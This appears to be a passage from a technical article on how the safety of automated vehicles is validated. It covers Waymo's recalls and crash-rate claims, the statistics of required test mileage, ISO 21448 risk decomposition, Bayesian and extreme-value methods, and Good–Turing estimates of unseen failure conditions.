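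According to the record, two of the eight cases, counting the person lying beside the car, came mainly from perception and three from prediction or planning. The cause of the other three is unclear. The sample is too small and selective to estimate what share of cases each cause accounts for. But it suggests that an unforeseen condition can be dangerous even when the sensors work, which agrees with the simulator studies, where perception alone explained few of the collisions.

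### Do the repairs hold?

The freeway cases are the most discouraging evidence. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognise and respond to closures. The seven Bay Area entries followed in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, between 16 and 29 June, installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight more cars were involved in closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

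California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. None of these closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November, Waymo had no final repair for the second freeway recall and was keeping its cars off freeways.

The June update may still have worked on the cases it was built for. Waymo attributes the second recall to unusual circumstances, and the later closures may have looked different from the earlier ones. A road crew can close a lane with many arrangements of signs, cones, trucks or police cars. Repairing the arrangements that have already caused trouble moves those scenarios from area 2 to area 1 but may leave similar ones in area 3, so a repair needs testing on new examples of the same kind. Nobody outside the company knows how many closures its cars handled correctly between July and October.

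Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more school-bus incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo installed it in stages until 17 November. The staged installation cannot explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is examining.

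On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall worked, for 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the main reason was that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo had finished the repair.

The weekly rate of incidents could have fallen sharply even though most of those NHTSA counted came after the repair. The faulty release was in wide use for about eight weeks before the repair was complete, and about 50 weeks passed between the repair and NHTSA's query. With invented counts of 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second, the weekly number would have dropped from 5 to 1.2. School holidays and a changing fleet would complicate a real calculation. The repair did not end the behaviour, and the later incidents may have a different cause from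 the one Waymo fixed. NHTSA is using its query to establish that cause and has not reached a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

### The crash rate

Waymo's own analysis found that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, although a reader of recall filings could easily conclude that the cars crash often. The analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Fortune reported that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Rivers mentions another Waymo figure, 95% fewer serious crashes, which rests on fewer events because serious crashes are rarer.

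The method compares Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Waymo can count its own crashes and miles directly, but the human rate is an estimate, and the result depends on how well it matches the places and roads where Waymo's cars drive. With a gap of 82%, the estimate could be off by a good deal and Waymo's rate would still be lower. The cars still injure people. In January 2026 one struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and federal investigators are looking into it.

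Almost none of the failures described above could affect this comparison, because an injury-crash rate counts only crashes that injure someone. Neither collision with the pickup caused injuries, nor did the 24 freeway incidents or the school-bus violations behind the 2025 recall. Driving at speed past road workers does not raise the rate unless a car injures someone in a crash.

Averages also obscure risks that are concentrated in particular places or times. The 13 construction-zone entries up to May 2026 work out at about one per 21 million miles of all Waymo driving. But seven of them happened on a single day in one region, and the entries mainly endangered people working in the zones. California's regulator based its ban on the presence of workers and equipment, which it said made the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety." Judging whether the cars are worse than human drivers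 in such places would require the rate at which human drivers enter closed lanes. Waymo made such a comparison for school buses but still recalled the software.

Unlike simulated estimates, road mileage samples conditions at their real frequency, so nobody has to guess the distribution *p*(*x*) or remember to include conditions such as smoke. The crash rate therefore reflects unlisted conditions too, in proportion to how often the fleet has met them. But the rate applies only to the software, roads and restrictions of that period, and the school-bus release introduced a new failure mode within a few weeks of entering service.

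## How much driving would prove the risk low enough?

Road mileage includes unlisted conditions in proportion to how often the fleet meets them, so developers could in principle keep driving until the record shows that the risk is low enough. The distance needed is simple to calculate, but it is usually so long that most research on the subject looks for ways to shorten it.

### The quantity to bound

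Burton defines the target as a weighted failure probability. Let *P*(*i*) be the probability that input *i* occurs in the operating domain, and count only inputs that meet the assumptions behind the safety requirement. Then:

failure probability = (sum of *P*(*i*) over the inputs on which the system fails) / (sum of *P*(*i*) over all the inputs counted)

The system is acceptably safe if one minus this value reaches a set minimum. Nobody knows *P* completely for a public road, so developers instead use the measured failure rate, which is the number of failed test inputs divided by the number tested. This rate treats all test inputs as equally likely, so, like the raw share of failures from a guided search, it can be far too high or too low if the test set contains difficult conditions more or less often than real driving does.

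Ordinary driving automatically weights triggering conditions by how often they occur, as long as the test routes resemble later use. This is why the worked example in ISO 21448 sets its validation target, the value testers must reach, as a distance.

### The distance without a failure

Let *A* be the highest acceptable rate of failures per kilometre. Assume that failures occur independently of each other, at a constant average rate, and never two at once. Their number over a distance *τ* then follows a Poisson distribution. A system exactly at the limit has *Aτ* failures on average, and the probability that it has *k* or fewer is:

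P(at most *k*) = Σ e^(−*Aτ*) (*Aτ*)^*i* / *i*!, for *i* from 0 to *k*

Testers choose *τ* so that this probability is no larger than *α*, the significance level. A system at the limit or worse then has at most a chance of *α* of passing by luck. If the test allows no failures, only the first term remains, so e^(−*Aτ*) = *α* and:

*τ* = −ln(*α*) / *A*

For 95% confidence, *α* is 0.05 and −ln(*α*) is 3.00. The car must therefore drive three times the acceptable average distance between failures without having one. ISO 21448 uses *α* for the confidence instead, so its formula contains ln(1 − *α*). Putting 0.95 into −ln(*α*) by mistake gives a distance 58 times too short.

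Take an illustrative limit of one collision per 3.85 million km. At 95% confidence, the car has to drive 11.5 million km without a collision. If the test allows one collision, *Aτ* has to be 4.74 and the distance rises to 18.3 million km. The longer test can still be the better choice, because a good system often fails the shorter one:

| True collision rate | Chance of passing 11.5 million km with no collision | Chance of passing 18.3 million km with at most one |
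|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 5% | 5% |
| Half the limit | 22% | 31% |
| A tenth of the limit | 74% | 92% |

The required distance also depends on the confidence level, for which the standard sets no minimum. The standard's example uses 67%, which would reduce the distance here to 4.3 million km, but a system at the limit would then pass one time in three. At 99% the distance is 17.7 million km.

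### After a failure

Suppose the car has a collision after 9 million km of the 11.5 million km test, and the testers carry on to 18.3 million km and treat the run as a test that allowed one collision. The system would then have two chances to pass, but the calculation assumed only one. A system at the limit would pass this combined procedure 7.6% of the time, not 5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) rules out such extensions for this reason.

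If the developers repair the software, the first 9 million km were driven by a different system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test mileage as support for a reliability claim only if the software version is the same. A repair can remove one triggering condition and introduce another, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. The count therefore restarts at zero, and the total distance becomes at least 20.5 million km.

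Even with restarts, a system can still pass by luck. If every repair leaves the system exactly at the limit, each new attempt has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts is 51%. A developer who reports a pass should therefore also report the failed attempts.

A sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets testers check results as they come in and stop when the evidence is strong enough. It is useful when failures occur and developers leave the software unchanged. But it rarely shortens the minimum distance. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, it could shorten that distance only if testers accepted a chance of about 92% or more that they would reject a system good enough to pass.

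### A limit older than automated cars

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Their target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion hours, so the formula requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing could not establish such rates. It also found that models that extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers correct errors would still require too much testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise called the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

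*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to automated cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. Showing by a conventional test that they are 20% better would take about 5 billion miles. Fortune (2016) quoted a statement by Paddock that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would be too few to support statistical conclusions about safety.

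That claim was right for deaths but too strong for injuries. The RAND report gives a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula about 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough.

Waymo's fleet had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, close to the distance that seemed impractical ten years earlier. But the formula assumes a constant failure rate, and the fleet used many software releases over those miles. More frequent outcomes can be compared after far fewer miles. Waymo reports 0.29 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles, against 1.61 for human drivers. Over 10 million miles, that is about three crashes rather than 16, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Outsiders can't repeat this calculation for most other companies. IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, points out that these companies publish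 little or nothing about their mileage and that no national rule requires them to.

### Counting something more frequent than harm

ISO 21448 shortens the required test distance by counting an earlier and more frequent event in the causal chain. Its example is an emergency braking system that brakes unnecessarily, so that the car behind may run into the braking car. In the example, such braking is acceptable if it happens no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers estimate the average distance people drive per rear-end collision by dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of these collisions, and they can add a safety factor.

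This is cautious, because most unnecessary braking harms nobody. The standard therefore splits the accepted rate of harm *A* into four factors:

*A* = *R* × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

Here *R* is the acceptable rate of unnecessary braking, the hazardous behaviour (HB). P(E|HB) is the probability that another vehicle is close enough behind to be in danger. P(C|E) is the probability that its driver cannot avoid the collision, and P(S|C) is the probability that the collision is severe enough to count.

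If the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, which are invented values, only one unnecessary braking in a hundred causes harm. The limit of one harmful collision per 3.85 million km then becomes one unnecessary braking per 38,500 km, and the required test distance falls from 11.5 million km to about 115,000 km. This reduction is only as reliable as the three probabilities. For example, if the probability that the driver behind fails to react is twice the assumed value, the required test distance doubles.

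Putze and colleagues find three faults in this formula. One is that its probabilities leave out conditions that matter. P(S|C), for example, assumes that severity depends only on whether the collision was avoidable, but full braking on a motorway causes worse injuries than a brief jolt in town. The correct term is P(S|C,E,HB), which also depends on the situation and the behaviour.

The formula also assumes that one hazardous behaviour causes all of the harm. In the paper's ice-plate example, ice can hit the car because the car followed the truck too closely or swerved badly. If engineers allow each behaviour the full accepted rate, the total rate can be twice what they meant to accept.

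The remaining fault is to assume that the probabilities are the same for every car. A car that drives mostly on motorways, or that can drive itself only behind another vehicle, meets more trucks than one that avoids motorways and following other vehicles. Figures from an earlier model or from human drivers may therefore be wrong for the car under test.

### A sum over the known conditions

To correct these faults, Putze and colleagues add up the contributions of every known chain that leads to the harm *H*:

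P(*H*) ≤ Σ P(*T*) × P(*B*|*T*) × P(*E*|*B*,*T*) × P(*H*|*E*,*B*,*T*)

Each term in the sum covers one combination of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E*. The sum is an upper bound because two combinations can occur together, in which case it counts the harm twice.

But it is an upper bound only if the list is complete. Putze and colleagues explicitly assume that the harm occurs only as a result of a combination that someone has identified. Suppose the two ice-plate chains contribute 2 and 1 injuries per billion hours, and an unlisted condition contributes 5. The sum is 3, but the true rate is 8. Estimating the listed terms more accurately would not reveal the missing 5.

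Despite its faults, the standard's simpler formula has the advantage of including unlisted triggering conditions. Testers count every instance of unnecessary braking on the road, whatever triggered it, so these conditions enter *R* in proportion to how often they occur. Testers lose this advantage if they break *R* down further into separate triggering conditions. Even without that breakdown, the formula can misstate the risk if an unlisted trigger also changes the later factors, for instance by causing braking mainly in dense traffic, where another vehicle is nearly always close behind.

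*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) breaks the behaviour down more broadly, and ISO 21448 has adopted the method in an annex. The paper considers collisions with stationary objects on the road. If a car meets fewer than one such object per 100 km and hits fewer than one in 1,000 of them, it has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. Either estimate can be wrong and their error probabilities add up, so two estimates at 97.5% confidence give a combined confidence of at least 95%.

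The direct test would take 300,000 km of driving without a collision. If testers instead estimate separately how often the car meets an object and how often it fails when it does, they need nearly 3,700 encounters without a failure. At one object per 100 km, the car would have to drive almost 370,000 km to meet that many, which is farther than in the direct test. Separate estimates save effort only if testers can get them in different ways, such as the frequency of objects from traffic data and the failure rate from staged encounters. The staged objects must then resemble the ones on real roads, including the strange ones.

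### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reviewed ten ways to reduce the test distance. For each, they asked whether its effect can be measured, what could invalidate the result, what engineers still need before they can use it, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They describe their ratings as subjective.

| Approach | How it saves driving | Main obstacle |
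|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | Counts hazardous behaviour instead of harm | Overlooked dependencies between the factors |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | Estimates triggers and failures per trigger separately | Older data may not fit the new system |
| Redundancy | Sets separate targets for independent channels | Channels may share weaknesses |
| Lower confidence | Accepts a greater chance of error | Hard to justify |
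| Sequential testing | Avoids some restarts | Rarely lowers the minimum distance |
| Bayesian statistics | Adds knowledge from before the test | No standard way to express that knowledge |
| High-yield routes | Seeks out difficult roads | No proven correction back to normal driving |
| Extreme value analysis | Learns from near misses | Results depend on how engineers measure a near miss |
| Virtual field tests | Replays old recordings through new software | No published method for transferring data to new sensors |
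| Scenario-based testing | Tests selected situations | No agreed level of sufficient coverage |

They conclude that every approach has gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace road testing. The car supplier Continental funded the work and employs two of the authors. The negative conclusion is more credible because a supplier would benefit from shorter tests.

Practice has not followed the formula either. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a newer specification for automated driving, which suggests about as much road testing for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions as for today's assistance systems. Errors have more serious consequences when no driver is watching, so the formula would normally give a much larger amount of testing for self-driving cars.

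Scenario-based testing has become the dominant response to Kalra and Paddock, according to *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026). De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues use such testing to estimate risk in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2021). They sort driving into categories, such as another car cutting in, count how often each occurs in recorded traffic, and simulate the automated car's response. They then multiply the frequency by the probability of a crash and of an injury.

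The frequencies are the easier part to estimate. Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos (2023), in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, report 6,316 cut-ins in more than 110,000 km of European motorway driving, or about one every 17 km. They add up the risks of all categories to get an upper bound on the total risk, and say that the categories should cover the complete operating domain. As with the sum over known chains, the total omits the risk from any category that nobody has defined.

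### Starting from prior knowledge

A classical confidence of 95% means that a car with the highest acceptable failure rate would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record. It is not the probability that the car is safe enough. Bayesian inference does give that probability, but it requires a prior, which is how probable each failure rate was before the test. The test results then make some rates more probable and others less.

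The choice of prior can matter as much as the driving. With an even prior, which treats all rates as equally probable beforehand, a failure-free test at 95% takes 3.00/*A*, the same distance as before. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice when no prior knowledge is claimed, it takes 1.92/*A*. In the collision example, this cuts the distance from 11.5 to 7.4 million km without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend using the even prior until there is a generally accepted way to build expert knowledge or earlier data into a prior.

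Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for a single belief instead of a complete prior, such as "I am 90% confident that this car's rate of fatal events is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers". They also ask for a lower limit on the rate any car could achieve. Many priors fit these constraints, and they use the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a test without deaths, that prior puts the remaining 10% of probability just above the human rate, where it is hardest to rule out by death-free driving.

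Let *θ* be the prior confidence, *ε* the ambitious target rate and *p* the human rate. After *n* death-free miles, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are approximately:

odds = *θ*/(1 − *θ*) × e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*)

A probability of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double them. The table shows the distance required for several starting points. Zhao and colleagues report the values for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the same formula.

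| Confidence before the test that the car meets the ambitious target | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who is already 95% confident that the risk is low enough needs no road test at all. When Bayesian inference reduces the driving required, the evidence behind the prior has to justify the reduction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, which conventional methods can verify, might justify a strong prior. This is a demanding claim for perception, because being 90% confident of a rate 100 times better than a human's already means believing that no unlisted condition makes much difference.

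A single death also weakens a strong prior. If the goal is a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and one death occurs during the test, the assessor who started at 90% needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor with an even prior. A car 100 times safer than human drivers would very rarely be in a fatal crash, so the death is strong evidence against the belief that made the shorter test possible.

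The method can also apply evidence from one software version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. Few developers could justify 99% confidence that a retrained perception network is no worse before testing it. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car is moved to a new city.

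All of these results assume that each mile is an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that, when no failures occur, even a little doubt about independence eventually undermines confidence. This is because a very long clean record could come from a safe car or from tests that kept repeating the same easy situation. Isolated failures can let confidence grow further, because they suggest that the tests are not all repeating one another. Miles that a fleet drives around the same sunny suburb should therefore count for less than the formula assumes.

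### Extrapolating from near misses

The Poisson formula uses only the number of collisions, which is zero both for a car that never came close to another vehicle and for one that repeatedly stopped with centimetres to spare. Extreme value analysis uses how close the car came to colliding to estimate how often a collision would occur.

Engineers first need a measure of how close a car came to a collision. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) apply one, the brake threat number, to data from Volvo cars in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*. It is the deceleration a car needs to avoid a collision, divided by the maximum its brakes can deliver. In the earlier example of a car at 54 km/h, the number is 0.5 if the car starts braking 28 metres before the point where it must stop, and 1 if it starts at 14 metres. Above 1, braking can no longer prevent the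 collision.

They then choose a threshold *u*, keep only the events above it, and fit a curve to the tail. For a high enough threshold, theory says that a generalised Pareto distribution usually fits:

P(*X* > *x*, given *X* > *u*) = (1 + *ξ*(*x* − *u*)/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* describes how far events typically exceed the threshold, and the shape *ξ* describes how quickly the tail thins. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) uses an expression of this form to estimate the probability of a collision during overtaking. The estimated collision rate is the probability at *x* = 1 multiplied by the rate of threshold events.

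The answer depends strongly on *ξ*. Suppose a car exceeds 0.5 once every 1,000 km, and *σ* is 0.05:

| Shape *ξ* | Estimated distance between collisions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 million km |
| 0 (the limiting case) | 22 million km |
| −0.05 | 1 billion km |
| −0.1 | no collisions, ever |

After 100,000 km, the engineers would have about 100 events above the threshold, and the typical error in *ξ* would be around 0.1. The estimate of *σ* would also shift and offset part of the error, but the uncertainty would still span orders of magnitude. A lower threshold gives more events, but those events are less informative about collisions. Wu and colleagues try to balance several criteria when choosing the threshold, and report confidence intervals with their estimates.

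There is some evidence that the extrapolation works. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied it to a 250,000 km field test, and the result agreed reasonably well with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. With the same distance, the formula for failure-free driving could have ruled out only rates above about one collision per 83,000 km. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2016) compared two measures and found that the choice affects the result, and that a measure based on when a collision becomes inevitable is more robust than one based on the collision itself.

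Op den Camp and colleagues write that measures such as the time left before a collision are useful in development, but that no statistical analysis can turn them into a figure for residual risk. The rear-end result suggests that this claim is too sweeping. Drivers who follow too closely have many near misses and occasionally a crash, and both arise in the same way, so near misses can predict crashes.

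Extrapolation assumes that collisions are a more extreme version of the near misses in the data, which may not be true of perception failures. If a detector usually notices pedestrians a little late, the car will brake hard many times before it hits anyone, so the near misses help predict collisions. But if the detector fails completely in heavy smoke, the car may drive normally for millions of kilometres and then hit someone without braking, and its earlier near misses would not have predicted that collision.

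Such a failure can be missing from the data even after it has occurred. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies that estimate crash risk on roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from near misses in automated cars' own perception data. Like the fleet records described earlier, these data omit any pedestrian the perception system never detected. To assess perception this way, engineers need an independent record of what was there, from roadside cameras or a second set of sensors.

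The method is more promising for unnecessary braking. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (Schrimpf, Betschinske and Peters, 2024) proposes measuring how close an emergency system came to braking unnecessarily. False objects can repeatedly raise the system's internal estimate of danger without quite triggering the brakes, which gives engineers data to fit the tail of the distribution. The test is no longer black-box, because it requires access to that internal estimate. The extrapolation would still miss a false object that appears suddenly and at full strength.

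## Why does a complex operating domain leave conditions unseen?

When a false object appears suddenly and at full strength, earlier test data contains no sign of it. The risk from the conditions that trigger such errors depends on how many of them the operating domain contains and how rare each one is. Developers cannot list and test them all, because the factors that describe a road environment combine in too many ways, nobody knows how often each combination occurs, and roads, objects and software keep changing.

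### Too many combinations

Suppose engineers describe the operating domain with 20 factors, such as the weather, the road surface and the colour of a pedestrian's clothes, and allow five values for each. That gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. At 54 seconds a run, as in the braking check described earlier, one computer would need about 163 million years to try them all.

Some combinations are impossible, which slightly reduces the number to cover. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) defines scenario classes by yes/no features, so *n* features give 2ⁿ classes, and then removes contradictory classes, such as overtaking on a single-lane road. In its small example, three features give eight classes and the recorded drive contains one of them, for a coverage of 12.5%.

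Pairwise testing, the combinatorial sampling described earlier, is a common alternative to testing every combination. Any two of the 20 factors have 25 pairs of values, and there are 190 ways to choose two factors, so the whole domain has only 4,750 pairs. Each test covers 190 of them, so testers need at least 25 tests to cover every pair. In practice they need a few dozen, which take less than an hour of computing. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* lists such combinatorial criteria among the workable substitutes for full coverage, and describes how much coverage is enough as an active area of research.

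If the system passes every test, no pair of listed values causes a failure on its own every time it occurs. That is useful to know, but it leaves out a lot:

- **Larger combinations.** The same 20 factors have 142,500 triples of values. Fifty tests can contain at most 57,000 of them, or 40%.
- **Values between the listed ones.** A list with "dry" and "wet" omits a damp road after the rain has stopped. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, uses this example to show that a learned system may treat such a road arbitrarily as dry or as wet.
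- **Occasional failures.** If a pair causes a failure in 30% of runs, a single test misses it 70% of the time.
- **Unlisted factors.** Koopman's team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothes, apparently because its training data contained no rain and no construction zones. A list without clothing colour would not have led testers to look for this.

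The relation between objects can matter as much as their presence. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. The car should stop at the fixed sign, let the pedestrian cross and drive on, but at the hand-held sign it must wait until the worker turns the sign round. A test plan that records only which objects are present would count the two scenes as the same case.

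In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) consider triggering conditions hardest to anticipate when they depend on several states of the environment and the system at once. An engineer can easily guess that low light will affect a camera, but can hardly predict a failure that depends on such a combination. Burton and McDermid conclude that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in a complex system.

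### Unknown frequencies

Calculating the risk requires knowing how often each combination occurs, as well as which combinations are possible, because some occur every day and others almost never. Burton's failure probability is therefore weighted by these frequencies, which nobody knows completely. Burton adds that a lower target failure rate requires a more exact estimate of the actual rate.

Weather records and traffic counts can supply the frequencies of each factor's values separately. For 20 factors with five values each, that means 80 numbers, since the five frequencies of a factor add up to one. These numbers don't determine how often each of the 95 trillion combinations occurs.

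Suppose 25% of driving happens in the dark, 2% in heavy rain, and 1% with a darkly dressed pedestrian ahead. If the three conditions were independent, they would coincide in 0.005% of driving. They probably aren't independent, because people wear dark coats in winter, when evenings are dark and wet. The separate figures are consistent with any value from zero to 1%, and 1% is 200 times the estimate that assumes independence.

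Counting a rare combination directly takes a long time. Engineers need roughly 100 occurrences to estimate a frequency to within about 10%, so they would have to record about 100 billion kilometres for a combination that occurs once per billion kilometres.

### A changing domain

The frequencies also vary by place and season. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) points out that many European city centres separate bicycles from cars, whereas traffic in India is largely mixed. Koopman's more local examples are chairs that residents put out to keep a parking space, Halloween, and students running across a busy road from the bus just before lectures start. An ice-cream van is ordinary in July but may be new to a detector in January.

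New vehicles, clothes and road signs come into use after the tests end. People may also change their behaviour around automated cars, for instance by stepping into the road once they learn that the cars stop. Each software release can also turn a harmless situation into a triggering condition, as a Waymo release did with school buses.

### The heavy tail

Very rare conditions become a problem when there are so many of them that together they account for much of the risk. Statisticians call this a heavy tail.

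Two hypothetical systems each fail once per 100,000 km overall. System A has ten triggering conditions, each of which causes a failure once per million km. System B has 10,000, each of which causes a failure once per billion km. Testers drive each system for 10 million km and then repair every condition they have seen.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering conditions | 10 | 10,000 |
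| Failures during the test | about 100 | about 100 |
| Different conditions seen | 10 | about 100 |
| Failure rate before the repairs, per km | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Average failure rate after the repairs, per km | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

In system A, each condition occurs ten times on average, so the chance that testers miss a particular one is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. In system B, each condition occurs only 0.01 times on average, so 99% of them remain unseen. The engineers have made about 100 repairs to system B and reduced its failure rate by 1%. A fleet that drives 100 million km a year with this system would still have about 990 failures a year, almost all from conditions the engineers have never seen.

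The example is rescaled from Koopman's (2018) NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*. Koopman imagined a billion test miles and either 100 or 100,000 kinds of surprise. With 100,000 kinds, fixing every surprise that occurred would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

Real systems probably lie between the two extremes. Suppose a system has 10 conditions that each occur once per million kilometres, 100 that each occur once per 10 million, 1,000 once per 100 million and 10,000 once per billion. Each group causes 1 failure per 100,000 km, so the system starts with 4.0. Repairing every condition seen lowers the rate to 2.3 after 10 million km of driving, 1.3 after 100 million and 0.4 after a billion. Each tenfold increase in driving removes about as many failures as one group causes.

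*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that a heavy tail may make it too expensive for any developer to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios under ISO 21448, even when all the evidence about known hazards favours release.

Whether driving has a tail this heavy is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark in the title of his slide on the subject. The more recent article treats a heavy tail as the expected case. It cites the robotaxi companies' continued use of remote staff as a sign that they can't catch all the rare cases. This is some evidence, but companies could also keep such staff to deal with common problems. The recall filings show new kinds of failure appearing after many millions of miles, but they are too selective to show how heavy the tail is.

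The example also assumes that each repair fixes exactly one condition. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that engineers can do better by generalising from what they observe to classes of unusual situations. If training on a deer also teaches the detector to recognise turkeys and escaped goats, system B improves faster than the table shows.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

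Testers see about 100 failures in each system, but they can distinguish A from B by how often the triggering conditions repeat. In system A, the same ten conditions recur, while in system B nearly every failure comes from a new condition.

The Good–Turing estimate turns this observation into a number. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War and needed the probability of something that had not yet occurred. Statisticians call the total probability of all such unseen kinds the missing mass. For driving, if *f*₁ is the number of conditions that occurred exactly once and *τ* is the distance driven, then:

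estimated failure rate from unseen conditions = *f*₁ / *τ*

To see why it works, take one condition that causes failures at a rate *λ* per kilometre. The probability that it doesn't occur over the distance *τ* is e^(−*λτ*). If it doesn't occur, nobody repairs it and it continues to add *λ* to the failure rate, so on average it adds *λ*e^(−*λτ*). The probability that it occurs exactly once is *λτ*e^(−*λτ*). Dividing this by *τ* gives *λ*e^(−*λτ*) again. The two quantities are equal whatever the condition's rate, so their sums over all conditions are also equal. Testers don't need to know how many conditions exist or how rare they are.

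The estimate recovers both failure rates in the example. System A has on average 0.0045 conditions that occur exactly once, and dividing by 10 million km gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. System B has 99, which gives 9.9 × 10⁻⁶.

These are averages over many imagined tests. In a single test of system B, the number of conditions seen once would vary by about ten either way, so the estimate would typically be within 10% of the truth. In a single test of system A, that number would almost certainly be zero, so the estimate would be zero too. That estimate could be far too low, because a condition that occurs once per 10 million km has a 37% chance of not appearing in the test. If missed, it would add 10⁻⁷ failures per km, about 200 times system A's calculated rate, without changing the count. The method can therefore reveal a heavy tail after a fairly short test, but proving a very low failure rate still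 takes about as much driving as the formula for failure-free distance requires.

### From species to software

Ecologists have used estimates of this kind for decades. They catch insects in a rain forest, count the species that appear once or twice, and infer how much they have missed. They distinguish the share of species they have found from the share of individuals that belong to those species. Biologists have described only about 14% of an estimated 8.7 million species on Earth, but the chance that a randomly caught animal belongs to a known species is much higher than 14%. The share of individuals is the relevant one for safety, because it reflects how often something new will turn up.

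*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. Each input is treated as an individual animal, and its species is what the program does with it, such as the path it takes through the code. A tester who has found no bug can still use the number of paths that occurred only once to estimate the probability that the next input takes a new path. If a bug can appear only on a new path, this probability is an upper limit on the probability that the next input reveals a bug. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, using 8.2 months of computing, and found reasonably low bias that decreased as the tests went on.

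Later work found that the estimate can be too high or too low. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that it can be far too high when new items occur together. In their hypothetical program, the hundredth input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, and the number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one such block, and there are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the typical error of their improved method was a fifth of the original method's.

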